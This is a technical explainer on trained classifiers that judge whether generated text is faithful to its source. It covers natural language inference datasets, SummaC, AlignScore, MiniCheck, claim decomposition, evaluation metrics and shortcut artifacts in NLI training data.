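# Trained classifiers for judging whether generated text is faithful to its source

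## Faithfulness as a question of textual entailment

A faithfulness classifier is a model trained to score or label whether a source text supports what a language model wrote from it. Developers use these classifiers to check summaries, answers drawn from retrieved passages, and chatbot replies that should be based on a given document. Most of them developed from natural language inference (NLI), an older task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

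Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for six weeks of repairs. Traffic will use the Station Road bridge in the meantime.

A language model summarizes it as:

> The council will close the Station Road bridge for six weeks. The Mill Street bridge opened in 1931.

The first sentence of the summary contradicts the source, in which the Station Road bridge is open and carrying the traffic. The second gives a date that isn't in the source. An output is *faithful* if its source supports every statement in it, so both sentences are unfaithful. *Factuality* instead means truth about the world. If the Mill Street bridge did open in 1931, the second sentence is factual but still unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example: if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless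 is a hallucination, even if water is in fact odorless.

The two mistakes about the bridges also differ in kind. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call an error *intrinsic* when the summary misuses material from the source, and *extrinsic* when it adds material that nobody could infer from the source. Closing the wrong bridge is an intrinsic error, and the date is an extrinsic one. An intrinsic error doesn't have to contradict the source. In one of their examples, a summary calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London, but the article mentions Khan only as a candidate, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Other papers can use the same words for different errors. Bao and colleagues later used "intrinsic" only for contradictions and "extrinsic" only for additions that are also not factual, and put additions a reader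 would accept as true or sensible in a separate "benign" class.

Researchers disagree about whether it is an error to add true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions could be welcome, since a writer's knowledge of the game improves a sports report. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools eleven datasets of human judgments, adopts the strict rule that only the source counts, because truth about the world depends on what the person judging knows and believes. The choice made little practical difference in 2020, when over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that Maynez and colleagues examined were false. It probably matters more for later models. *FaithBench* consists of deliberately hard cases, and the worst fault in 21% of its summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was benign.

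### Natural language inference

An NLI model receives a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and returns one of three labels. *Entailment* means the hypothesis is definitely true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means it is definitely false, and *neutral* means it could be either true or false.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI, the first entailment dataset large enough to train neural networks on. About 2,500 crowdworkers read captions of photographs, without seeing the photographs, and wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory caption for each. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (entailed), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradictory).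 This produced 570,152 pairs. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method to build MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls.

Entailment here is looser than logical proof. Workers on both datasets were instructed to use the premise and their knowledge of the world, so the label records what a sensible reader would conclude. Readers don't always agree. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for some pairs, and all five matched for 58% of those pairs.

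The idea behind the whole field is to treat the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, say that the source should entail everything in a summary. Part of the appeal is that natural language inference (NLI) offers hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, whereas datasets of summaries that people have checked for errors typically reach only around two thousand, according to Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*.

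Checking a summary needs two labels, supported and unsupported, while NLI has three: entailment, neutral and contradiction. Contradiction counts as unsupported. So does neutral, because, as Falke and colleagues point out, a summary shouldn't contain things its source leaves open. The probability of entailment can then serve directly as the score for support. Merging the two labels also resolves an annotation problem that Bowman and colleagues discuss. In their example, one sentence describes a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other describes a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking and neutral if they don't, but it is unsupported either way. The merger doesn't resolve their other example, in which a tourist who visited New York has visited "the city" only if the city is New York, because the label still changes between supported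 and unsupported depending on which city is meant.

People often rate summaries on scales with more than two levels, which researchers also reduce to two. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a set of small checkers and a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, counts a *claim* (the unit under test, usually a sentence) as unsupported if it is only partially supported. *TRUE* includes a dataset where people rated consistency from 1 to 5, and it labels a summary consistent only if every expert gave it a 5. An "unsupported" label can therefore mean anything from an invented event to a slightly careless phrase.

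### Where the two tasks differ

The obvious difference is length. The average premise has 14 words in SNLI and 22 in MultiNLI. In the ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact, the average length of the *grounding documents* (the sources for the check) ranges from 100 words to more than 1,800. In a long document, the evidence for one claim may be spread across several places. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview about airlines that blame bad weather and labor problems for their troubles. The summary says experts disagree that these problems are beyond the airlines' control, but the expert in the interview agrees about the weather and disputes only the claim about labor. Half of the summary's claim is therefore wrong, and detecting the error requires both speakers' remarks.

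The hypotheses also differ, because people wrote the ones in SNLI and MultiNLI. A person asked to invent a false caption can just write that the dogs are on a couch. Summarizers make stranger errors. Falke and colleagues found one that read an article about Prince George, who was about to become an older brother because the duchess was pregnant, and wrote that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child". Nearly every word of that comes from the source. An NLI model trained on human-written hypotheses has seen few errors like it. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) try to correct for this change of domain in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*.

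Steen and colleagues also show a case where faithfulness and entailment differ. A chatbot given a passage about pancakes replied "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", and annotators marked the reply faithful even though the passage does not entail that the chatbot loves anything. People judging dialogue tend to accept such remarks, which a literal entailment check would reject.

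### The first trials on summaries

Falke and colleagues tested whether NLI could pick out a correct summary from the many candidates a summarizer usually generates before it outputs one. They took five candidates for each of 200 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection, paid crowdworkers to mark the incorrect ones, and kept the 107 articles that had both correct and incorrect candidates. The summarizer's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of these articles. They then reranked the candidates with five NLI models, comparing each summary sentence with each source sentence. Two of the models increased the error rate, and one of these did no better than random choice. Two others reduced it slightly, to 39.3% and 38.3%. Only BERT, then a new kind of pretrained network, reduced it much, to 28.0%.

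For a final test on 100 fresh articles, Falke and colleagues used ESIM, one of the two models with a slight gain, because BERT wasn't ready in time. Errors rose from 26% to 29%. In a simpler test of choosing between a correct and an incorrect sentence about the same content, ESIM picked the incorrect one 32.4% of the time, BERT 35.9% and people 16.1%. One source sentence said that a home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection the day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% that this entailed the summary "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Falke and colleagues suspected that the models relied on word overlap, and concluded that off-the-shelf NLI was not good enough for the job.

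A year later, Maynez and colleagues supported using entailment to judge faithfulness. They had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four summarizers and by the BBC's own journalists, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. They then compared automatic scores with the annotators' judgments. The scores from an entailment classifier, a large BERT model trained on MultiNLI, had a rank correlation of 0.431 with faithfulness (1 would be perfect agreement). ROUGE, the standard measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary, reached at most 0.197, and a method based on generating and answering questions reached 0.044. When they used the entailment score to choose among the four summarizers' outputs, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single summarizer.

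These verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the models. Four of the five in the 2019 trial predate BERT, and Maynez and colleagues read the BERT result in that trial as agreeing with their own. Laban and colleagues later confirmed that older NLI models transfer badly to summaries. The two studies also applied different tests. Falke and colleagues asked whether the errors went away, and mostly they didn't. Maynez and colleagues asked whether entailment beat ROUGE, a weak baseline, and entailment's correlation of 0.431 is only moderate.

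The summaries probably mattered as well. The CNN/DailyMail summarizers mostly copied and recombined the article's own words, which makes errors hard to detect for a model that relies on word overlap. Between 63% and 72% of each BBC summarizer's outputs contained extrinsic errors, which often introduce words the article lacks. Premise length can't explain the difference in results, because Falke and colleagues gave their models sentence pairs, as in NLI training, while Maynez and colleagues gave theirs whole articles and still got the better result.

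Maynez and colleagues also caution against using entailment alone to measure quality. Any document entails its own first sentence, so a system that copies that sentence gets a perfect score for a poor summary.

### Measuring a checker

A faithfulness classifier returns a number, often between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the score above which a claim counts as supported. After that there are two ways to be right. The *acceptance rate* is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the *catch rate* is the share of unsupported claims that it flags. Here are invented results for 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported:

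| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The acceptance rate is 810/900, or 90%, and the catch rate is 60/100, or 60%. Plain accuracy is (810 + 60)/1,000, or 87%, which is lower than the 90% a checker would score by accepting everything. *Balanced accuracy* avoids rewarding that strategy by averaging the two rates: (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%. Accepting everything gets (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as guessing. The correction matters because the share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 83% across the datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

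Balanced accuracy does not measure how often a flag is right, which depends partly on how common unsupported claims are. In the table, the checker flags 150 claims, of which 60 (40%) are unsupported. If it had the same two rates on data where half the claims are unsupported, 86% of its flags would be right.

Raising the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more good claims. To compare checkers without choosing a threshold, many papers report the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of good claims rejected at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Say two supported claims score 0.9 and 0.6, and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The supported claim scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75.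 Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A checker that ranks claims perfectly can still be useless in practice. If it scores every supported claim 0.3 and every unsupported one 0.1, its AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags them all as unsupported. In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) tested how much this matters by fitting the threshold for eleven checkers on datasets other than the one being tested, as a user without labelled examples would have to. A large NLI model had the best average AUC but came second on accuracy, behind a question-answering system that was third on AUC.

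Balanced accuracy also depends on how the researchers set the threshold. In the *MiniCheck* comparison, one older checker averages 71.3% with a threshold tuned to each dataset and 62.1% with a threshold fixed at the midpoint of the checker's scores.

Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Laban and colleagues, and Opitz, treat supported text as positive, so a false positive is an error the checker misses. *TRUE* treats inconsistent text as positive, so a false positive is a consistent text wrongly flagged. *MiniCheck* uses both conventions. It codes supported claims as 1, but its introduction calls for a low false positive rate because most generated statements are correct, which makes sense only if a positive is an error. Balanced accuracy and AUC are the same under either convention, but precision and recall are not, so a "recall of 90%" can mean that a checker accepts 90%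 of supported claims or that it catches 90% of unsupported ones.

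## From entailment probabilities to a score for a whole output

### One pass through the model

A faithfulness classifier first joins the source and the claim into one sequence of *tokens* (words and pieces of words), with a marker between the two texts. An *encoder*, a network such as BERT or its successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, then represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the encoder recomputes every token's numbers using all the other tokens in both texts. If the source is the newspaper story about the Mill Street bridge and the claim is "The Mill Street bridge will close for six weeks," the network can therefore compare "six weeks" in the claim directly with "six weeks" in the source.

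A final layer turns the result into three numbers called *logits*, one each for entailment (E), neutral (N) and contradiction (C). Logits can have any size, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$P(E) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Hypothetical logits of 2, 1 and −1 for entailment, neutral and contradiction give probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The claim would pass a threshold of 0.5 on the entailment probability.

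T5 models produce text, so developers train them to output "1" for a supported claim and "0" for an unsupported one, and use the probability of "1" as the score. *MiniCheck* does this with its largest model, which has 770 million parameters.

A low entailment probability can mean either that the source contradicts a claim or that it is unrelated to the claim. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give the premise "I am a dog". The hypothesis "I am a cat", which contradicts it, scores 0.023, and "You are a cat", which is unrelated to it, scores 0.022. The difference hardly matters for a single short source, because the claim is unsupported either way. It matters more when the source comes in many pieces, because most pieces will be irrelevant to any given claim and their low scores shouldn't count against it.

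### SummaC

Developers usually split sources into pieces, partly because models accept limited input. RoBERTa accepts 512 tokens at a time, and cutting off the rest may remove the evidence. But a model can misjudge a summary even when the whole document fits. Laban and colleagues show a four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. An NLI model given both full texts assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment.

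Their solution, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. With M source sentences and N summary sentences, this gives an M × N matrix in which the entry $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j. For the same document, the matrix is:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
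| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no training beyond the NLI model's own, takes the maximum of each column and averages the maxima:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}$$

Taking the maximum makes sense because a summary sentence needs only one source sentence to support it. The maxima here are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which makes the problem with the third sentence clear. But their average is 0.67, so a threshold of 0.5 would still accept the summary.

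Averaging can hide errors in this way whenever most of an output is fine. Here is an invented example with the bridge story as the source. A summary has two sentences, "The Mill Street bridge will close for six weeks" and "It opened in 1931". Their column maxima are 0.95 and 0.10. The mean is (0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525, which passes at 0.5 even though half the summary is unsupported. A longer output hides the date better still:

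| Rule (invented scores) | One sentence at 0.95, one at 0.10 | Nine sentences at 0.95, one at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.525 | 0.865 |
| Geometric mean | 0.308 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Laban and colleagues found that the mean of the column maxima worked better than the minimum, even though the minimum looks like the right rule because an output is faithful only if its source supports every statement in it. On their benchmark of six summarization datasets, the mean had a balanced accuracy of 72.1% and the minimum had 68.8%. Even the maximum of the maxima, which judges a summary by its best-supported sentence alone, got 69.1%.

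The likely reason is noise in the checker's scores. If a checker wrongly gives a low score to 10% of supported sentences, independently of each other, a faithful three-sentence summary passes the minimum rule only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a ten-sentence one 35% of the time. The benchmark also somewhat favored the mean. Its summaries usually have three sentences or fewer, and Laban and colleagues tuned the threshold for each dataset, so they could set it high enough to catch one bad sentence in three. The mean loses both advantages when a long chatbot answer is checked at a fixed threshold.

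The column maximum has its own weakness, which is that one spurious high score anywhere in the document is enough to clear a sentence. SummaC's second version therefore uses the whole column. It sorts each column's scores into a histogram of H equal bins. With five bins, the first column above becomes [2, 0, 1, 0, 1], for two scores under 0.2, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one above 0.8. A small convolutional layer then applies one learned weight per bin:

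$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{b=1}^{H} w_b\,h_{jb}$$

Here $h_{jb}$ is the number of source sentences whose score for summary sentence j falls in bin b. The real model has 50 bins and so only 50 weights, which Laban and colleagues fitted on 10,000 artificial examples.

This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4% overall. The trained version did better than the zero-shot version on the BBC summaries from Maynez and colleagues (66.4% against 58.4%), but worse on the summaries from the 2019 reranking trial by Falke and colleagues (64.7% against 70.4%). It is also the older checker that lost about nine points in the *MiniCheck* comparison without tuned thresholds. Part of the reason may be that the histogram holds raw counts, so a longer document puts more scores in the lowest bin.

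### How finely to split

Laban and colleagues also tried other ways of dividing the texts. These are the balanced accuracies of the zero-shot version with two NLI models, one trained only on MultiNLI and one also trained on VitaminC, a fact-verification dataset:

| Source split into | Summary split into | MultiNLI | MultiNLI + VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4 | 72.1 |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4 | 73.1 |
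| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2 | 72.6 |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3 | 72.1 |

Laban and colleagues conclude that NLI models need sentence-level input, and their results for the MultiNLI model support this. For the other model, splitting the source gains nothing, and the best zero-shot result comes from comparing each summary sentence with the entire document. Much of the limitation apparently comes from MultiNLI rather than from NLI in general. Splitting the source still helps the convolutional version, which needs a column of scores as input and reaches 74.7% with pairs of sentences.

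Splitting text more finely also slows scoring. The news articles in one test set average 33 sentences, so a three-sentence summary takes about 100 passes through the model. On the same GPU, SummaC handled about 430 documents a minute, while a whole-document NLI model handled about 6,200.

AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues released in 2023, uses much larger pieces of the source. It cuts the source at sentence boundaries into chunks of about 350 words and splits the output into sentences. A RoBERTa model scores each sentence against each chunk. As in zero-shot SummaC, the method takes each sentence's highest score and averages these over the output. A 700-word article needs two or three passes per output sentence instead of 33, and a chunk that size can hold several related pieces of evidence.

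AlignScore's training data is also new. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore turns seven tasks into one: NLI, question answering, fact verification, paraphrase detection, sentence similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Every example becomes a context, a claim and a label. Depending on the original dataset, the label is either aligned or not aligned, one of the three NLI labels, or a similarity score between 0 and 1. The training set has 4.7 million examples, with up to 500,000 from each of more than 30 datasets, and training takes five days on eight GPUs.

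Question-answering datasets contain right answers but often no wrong ones, so AlignScore's training set includes answers that a T5 model produced by filling in words hidden from the passage. These were labeled as wrong, but many were right or nearly right. Wang and colleagues filtered those out, dropped four datasets that didn't help, and kept 452,000 examples, about a tenth of the original number. The same kind of RoBERTa model trained on this smaller set reached an average AUC of 0.841 across their benchmarks, compared with 0.832 for AlignScore.

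Their final model gets 0.864, but it starts from a DeBERTa model with NLI training, which scored 0.821 before seeing any of this data. AlignScore, trained on millions of examples from seven tasks, therefore beats a good NLI model of a newer type by about 0.01 AUC. That much training data didn't make it robust to formatting either, since it gave 0.98 to a sentence about mountains of "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence with "2000 ft".

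### Evidence in more than one place

When a claim depends on two source sentences, comparing it with one sentence at a time can fail completely. Yang and Huang illustrate this with a toy example:

| Premise | Probability that it entails "Capital of CountryA is CityA" |
|---|---|
| CityA is a capital city. | 0.030 |
| CityA is a city of CountryA. | 0.117 |
| Both sentences together | 0.632 |

The column maximum would be 0.117, and no other way of combining 0.030 and 0.117 would show that the two sentences work together. The model has to process them in the same pass. (The inference isn't airtight, since Munich is a capital city and a city in Germany, so 0.632 may be about right.)

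Larger chunks solve the problem when the two sentences are close together. In the *MiniCheck* tests, which include many claims of this kind, SummaC was faster and more accurate with paragraphs than with its usual single sentences. MiniCheck's own models use chunks of about 400 tokens or 500 words, depending on the model. But chunks don't help if the evidence is split between two documents, as it often is in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a system looks up several passages and a language model answers from them. MiniCheck checks a claim against each document separately and accepts it if at least one supports it. The developers note that they could join the documents, but none of their ten datasets required it.

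Yang and Huang propose to regroup the evidence before any NLI model processes it. Their method works as follows:

1. Cut the retrieved documents into chunks of up to 256 tokens, and use simple rules to filter out questions, opinions and other non-factual sentences.
2. Convert each chunk into a vector with a sentence encoder, so that chunks about similar things end up close together. Draw an edge between two chunks if they are no further apart than the average pair.
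3. Find the shortest path through this graph between every two chunks, and count how many of the paths use each edge. This count is the edge's *betweenness*. An edge with high betweenness tends to be a bridge between clusters.
4. Go through the edges from the highest count down, merging the groups at the two ends of each edge as long as the merged text stays within 1,024 tokens.
5. Run the NLI model on each merged group $D_k$ with the hypothesis "The answer to [question] is: [answer]", which gives an entailment score $e_k$. A separate model rates how relevant the group is, and dividing each rating by their sum gives a weight $\tilde r_k$.

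The final score is the weighted average $\sum_k \tilde r_k e_k$, with a threshold of 0.4. Weighting by relevance keeps unrelated groups from lowering the score of a supported answer.

One question asks what position the manager of the football club Tianjin Quanjian used to hold, and the answer is "Captain". One passage identifies the manager as Fabio Cannavaro, and another says that Cannavaro was a captain. The best score from any single passage is 0.115, but the score rises to 0.842 after the method merges the two passages.

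To test this on a larger scale, Yang and Huang took questions that require exactly two documents from the question-answering dataset HotPotQA and had a language model write wrong answers to them. Checkers then had to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. On the hardest set, where the wrong answers combine true facts incorrectly, most small NLI models did little better than guessing. The grouping method raised the accuracy of HHEM-2.1-Open, which has only 60 million parameters, from 52.5% to about 82%. MiniCheck's Flan-T5 model already scored 78.3% alone and rose to 85.0%, while TrueTeacher, with 11 billion parameters, fell slightly from 81.1% to 80.2%. The method therefore mostly makes up for a weak checker. That is still useful because the grouping step adds only 18 milliseconds to a check.

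Yang and Huang call the grouping the main source of the improvement, but accuracy fell more when they removed the scoring stage (23.3 points) than when they removed the grouping (19.6 points).

The gains also vary widely by dataset. RAGTruth is a collection of language model answers in which people marked hallucinations. Results on it use F1, which combines precision and recall. On its questions, F1 rises from 31.9 for HHEM alone to 85.8. On its texts generated from data tables, F1 falls from 78.3 to 41.0, although HHEM got its 78.3 by flagging nearly everything. Yang and Huang think that table entries don't resemble each other the way related sentences do. On HaluEval, another benchmark, the method reaches only 58% accuracy. It groups text by similarity and ignores logical order, so it will probably do poorly whenever the two halves of an argument look unrelated.

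### Splitting claims into atomic facts

Claims, like sources, can need splitting. The airline sentence from *MiniCheck*, in which experts supposedly disagree about weather and labor problems, contains four facts, and only one of them is wrong. If a model scores such a sentence as a whole, the evidence for the supported parts can outweigh the evidence against the unsupported one. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting claims, addresses this problem.

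The usual remedy is *claim decomposition*, in which a language model rewrites the sentence as a list of *atomic facts*, each making a single point, and the checker scores each fact separately. The sentence counts as supported only if every fact passes. Under a majority vote, two supported facts would outvote a false one, which is the problem decomposition is meant to fix. *CREDENCE* describes its rule inconsistently, once as a majority vote and once as a rule that a single refuted part refutes the whole.

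*MiniCheck* tested decomposition with eight checkers, including GPT-4 as a prompted judge, on nine of its ten datasets. The claims in the tenth were atomic facts already. Claims typically contained two to four facts, so the cost went up by the same factor. The average effect on balanced accuracy was small, from −3.3 to +1.2 points, but the results on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles look quite different:

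| Checker | Average change (points) | Change on CNN/DailyMail (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, zero-shot | +1.2 | +11.3 |
| AlignScore | +1.1 | +13.2 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 | +3.4 |
| MiniCheck (DeBERTa) | +0.1 | −4.3 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | −1.4 | −4.0 |
| QAFactEval | −1.9 | +7.4 |
| SummaC, convolutional | −3.3 | 0.0 |

That one dataset accounts for essentially all of the average gain for AlignScore and zero-shot SummaC. Its claims average 58 words, at least twice as many as in any of the other nine datasets, because each claim is a whole summary. AlignScore and SummaC normally average over the sentences of a summary, whereas decomposition requires every part to pass. The improvement may therefore come mostly from dropping the average rather than from using atomic facts. If so, splitting at full stops and taking the lowest sentence score would achieve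 much the same without a language model.

Two of the three MiniCheck models, however, perform worse on the same summaries when a splitter is used. They learn from their training data to check several facts at once, so splitting helps them less, and the splitter's mistakes still cause errors.

Later work mostly agrees that decomposition has no reliable benefit. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) builds on earlier findings that the effect depends on input length and checker strength. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking numerical claims into yes/no questions made a language model less accurate, mainly because some questions were about side issues and led its reasoning off topic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, calls the evidence mixed and notes that none of the work it covers has a criterion for when splitting a claim preserves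 its truth.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how finely to split. It compares several splitters, most of them with the same checker, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. On single sentences from biographies by ChatGPT, one prompt produced about 11 facts per sentence and a balanced accuracy of 72.6%. Another prompt, given to the same language model, produced about 3 facts and 82.3%. The first prompt generates trivia, such as the fact that a certain date is a date, and every extra fact is another chance to reject a faithful sentence. If a checker accepts 95% of supported facts and its mistakes are independent, it would pass 86% of faithful sentences with 3 facts each, but only 57% with 11.

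Splitting too little has the opposite effect. DyDecomp, the method from *Optimizing Decomposition*, uses the checker's confidence to learn when to split, and it averaged fewer than two pieces per input. On long answers from Microsoft Copilot, it accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. The splitter that Magomere and colleagues trained caught 50% of the unsupported answers but accepted only 61% of the supported ones. Balanced accuracy was 51% for DyDecomp and 56% for the trained splitter, so neither did much better on these long answers than the 50% expected from guessing. DyDecomp also ran with a different checker, so the difference may not be due to splitting alone.

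Decomposition can also help if each fact gets its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checking each part of a claim against evidence for that part with checking every part against the evidence for the whole claim. On one dataset, splitting claims raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 points when each part had its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every part shared the same evidence. On another dataset, which had no evidence for individual parts, splitting lowered balanced accuracy by 5.2 points. Checking a summary against its source is closer to the shared case, because every fact is checked against the same document. Matching evidence to facts matters more when a system has to search for evidence, and *MiniCheck* acknowledges that decomposition may be necessary for retrieval even where it doesn't help the entailment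 check.

In principle, a checker that picks the best chunk for each fact does some of this matching within a single document. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) take this approach furthest in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*. They divide the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, which makes 31 overlapping pieces, and run a DeBERTa NLI model on every fact with every piece. A fact's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability. The output's score is based on the geometric mean of the fact scores, but a single fact scoring zero or below flags the whole output.

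On a set of news summaries, the same DeBERTa model given whole texts caught 52% of the hallucinated summaries, and 83% of its flags were right. The full method caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model split the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were right. This may suit an auditor who would rather check too many summaries than miss a hallucinated one. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from decomposition because, as Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge, the full method changes both the splitting of claims and the chunking of the source.

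Decomposition is easier to justify as a way to explain a verdict. A score of 0.2 for a long sentence doesn't show an editor which part is the problem, whereas a list of the sentence's four facts with one flagged does.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

A checker that receives one sentence at a time may get "It opened in 1931" without any indication of what "it" refers to. *Decontextualization* means rewriting such a sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example "The Mill Street bridge opened in 1931."

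*MiniCheck* had GPT-4 rewrite claims to include missing context in the seven datasets where claims depend on it. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve the average score of any of the eight checkers. GPT-4 and AlignScore stayed level, and the others lost between 0.1 and 1.4 points. The cost of running GPT-4 as the checker rose from $107 to $161. According to *MiniCheck*, the rewriting didn't help because checkers can often guess the missing context, since the source and the claim are about the same thing. For example, if a document is about one bridge, a checker can guess that "it opened in 1931" refers to that bridge.

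That explanation holds only if the system already has the right document. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles mentions "John Smith's support for government regulations", and a splitter extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim reads like a complete statement, with no pronoun to resolve. But a system that searches for evidence might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was correct. The shortened claim would probably pass if it were checked against the podcast.

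Splitting the source into chunks can cause the same problem. Oukelmoun and colleagues report that the main bottleneck in their system is pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which leads to false contradictions. A chunk that begins "She resigned the next day" is weak evidence about any particular person, even when the claim names that person.

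## Adversarially collected inference data

However a checker divides up its texts, it uses an NLI model to judge each pair, and those judgments depend on the model's training examples. SNLI and MultiNLI, the standard training sets, contain shortcuts that let a model score well without determining whether one text follows from another. Researchers responded by collecting examples on which these shortcuts fail, often by paying people to find cases that a model gets wrong.

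### Shortcuts in the standard data

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right. A model can't tell what follows from a premise it never sees, so the classifier should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

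One set of SNLI examples shows how this is possible. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. In the entailed hypothesis, the dock has "at least three people" on it. In the neutral one, the woman sells the sticks to support her family. In the contradictory one, she "is not taking money" for them.

A vague number suggests entailment, a purpose suggests neutral, and "not" suggests contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns *annotation artifacts* and trace some to the instructions. The sample answers about the two dogs included "There are animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick", and in the finished dataset "animals" and "outdoors" suggest entailment. "Cat" suggests contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

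Models that see the premise also benefit from these clues. The best of three full NLI models correctly labeled 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, but only 72.7% of those it got wrong. The second figure is still far above chance, so the model did use the premise, but less than its overall accuracy of 86.5% suggested. Relying on such clues could cause false alarms in a faithfulness checker. The story about the Mill Street bridge supports "The council will not close the Station Road bridge", but a model that associates "not" with contradiction may flag it.

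Deleting the easy examples doesn't solve the problem, because if every contradiction containing "no" is removed from the training set, "no" then predicts entailment or neutral. Another approach gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model already classifies well. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), this improved accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but SNLI's test set has the same artifacts, so ignoring them can't raise a model's score much.

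Word overlap is a different kind of shortcut because a model needs both texts to use it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treat a premise as entailing any sentence made from its words. Under that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor". Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates, and the rule gives the right answer for half of them. BERT and three older models, all trained on MultiNLI, were almost always right on that half but mostly scored below 10% on the other, where chance is 50%. When the subject and object were swapped, BERT was always wrong. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain the models' results.

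McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that break it, so training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the rule. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But BERT did not always generalize correctly from the added examples. In one experiment, these included passive premises that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail the hypothesis, apparently because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

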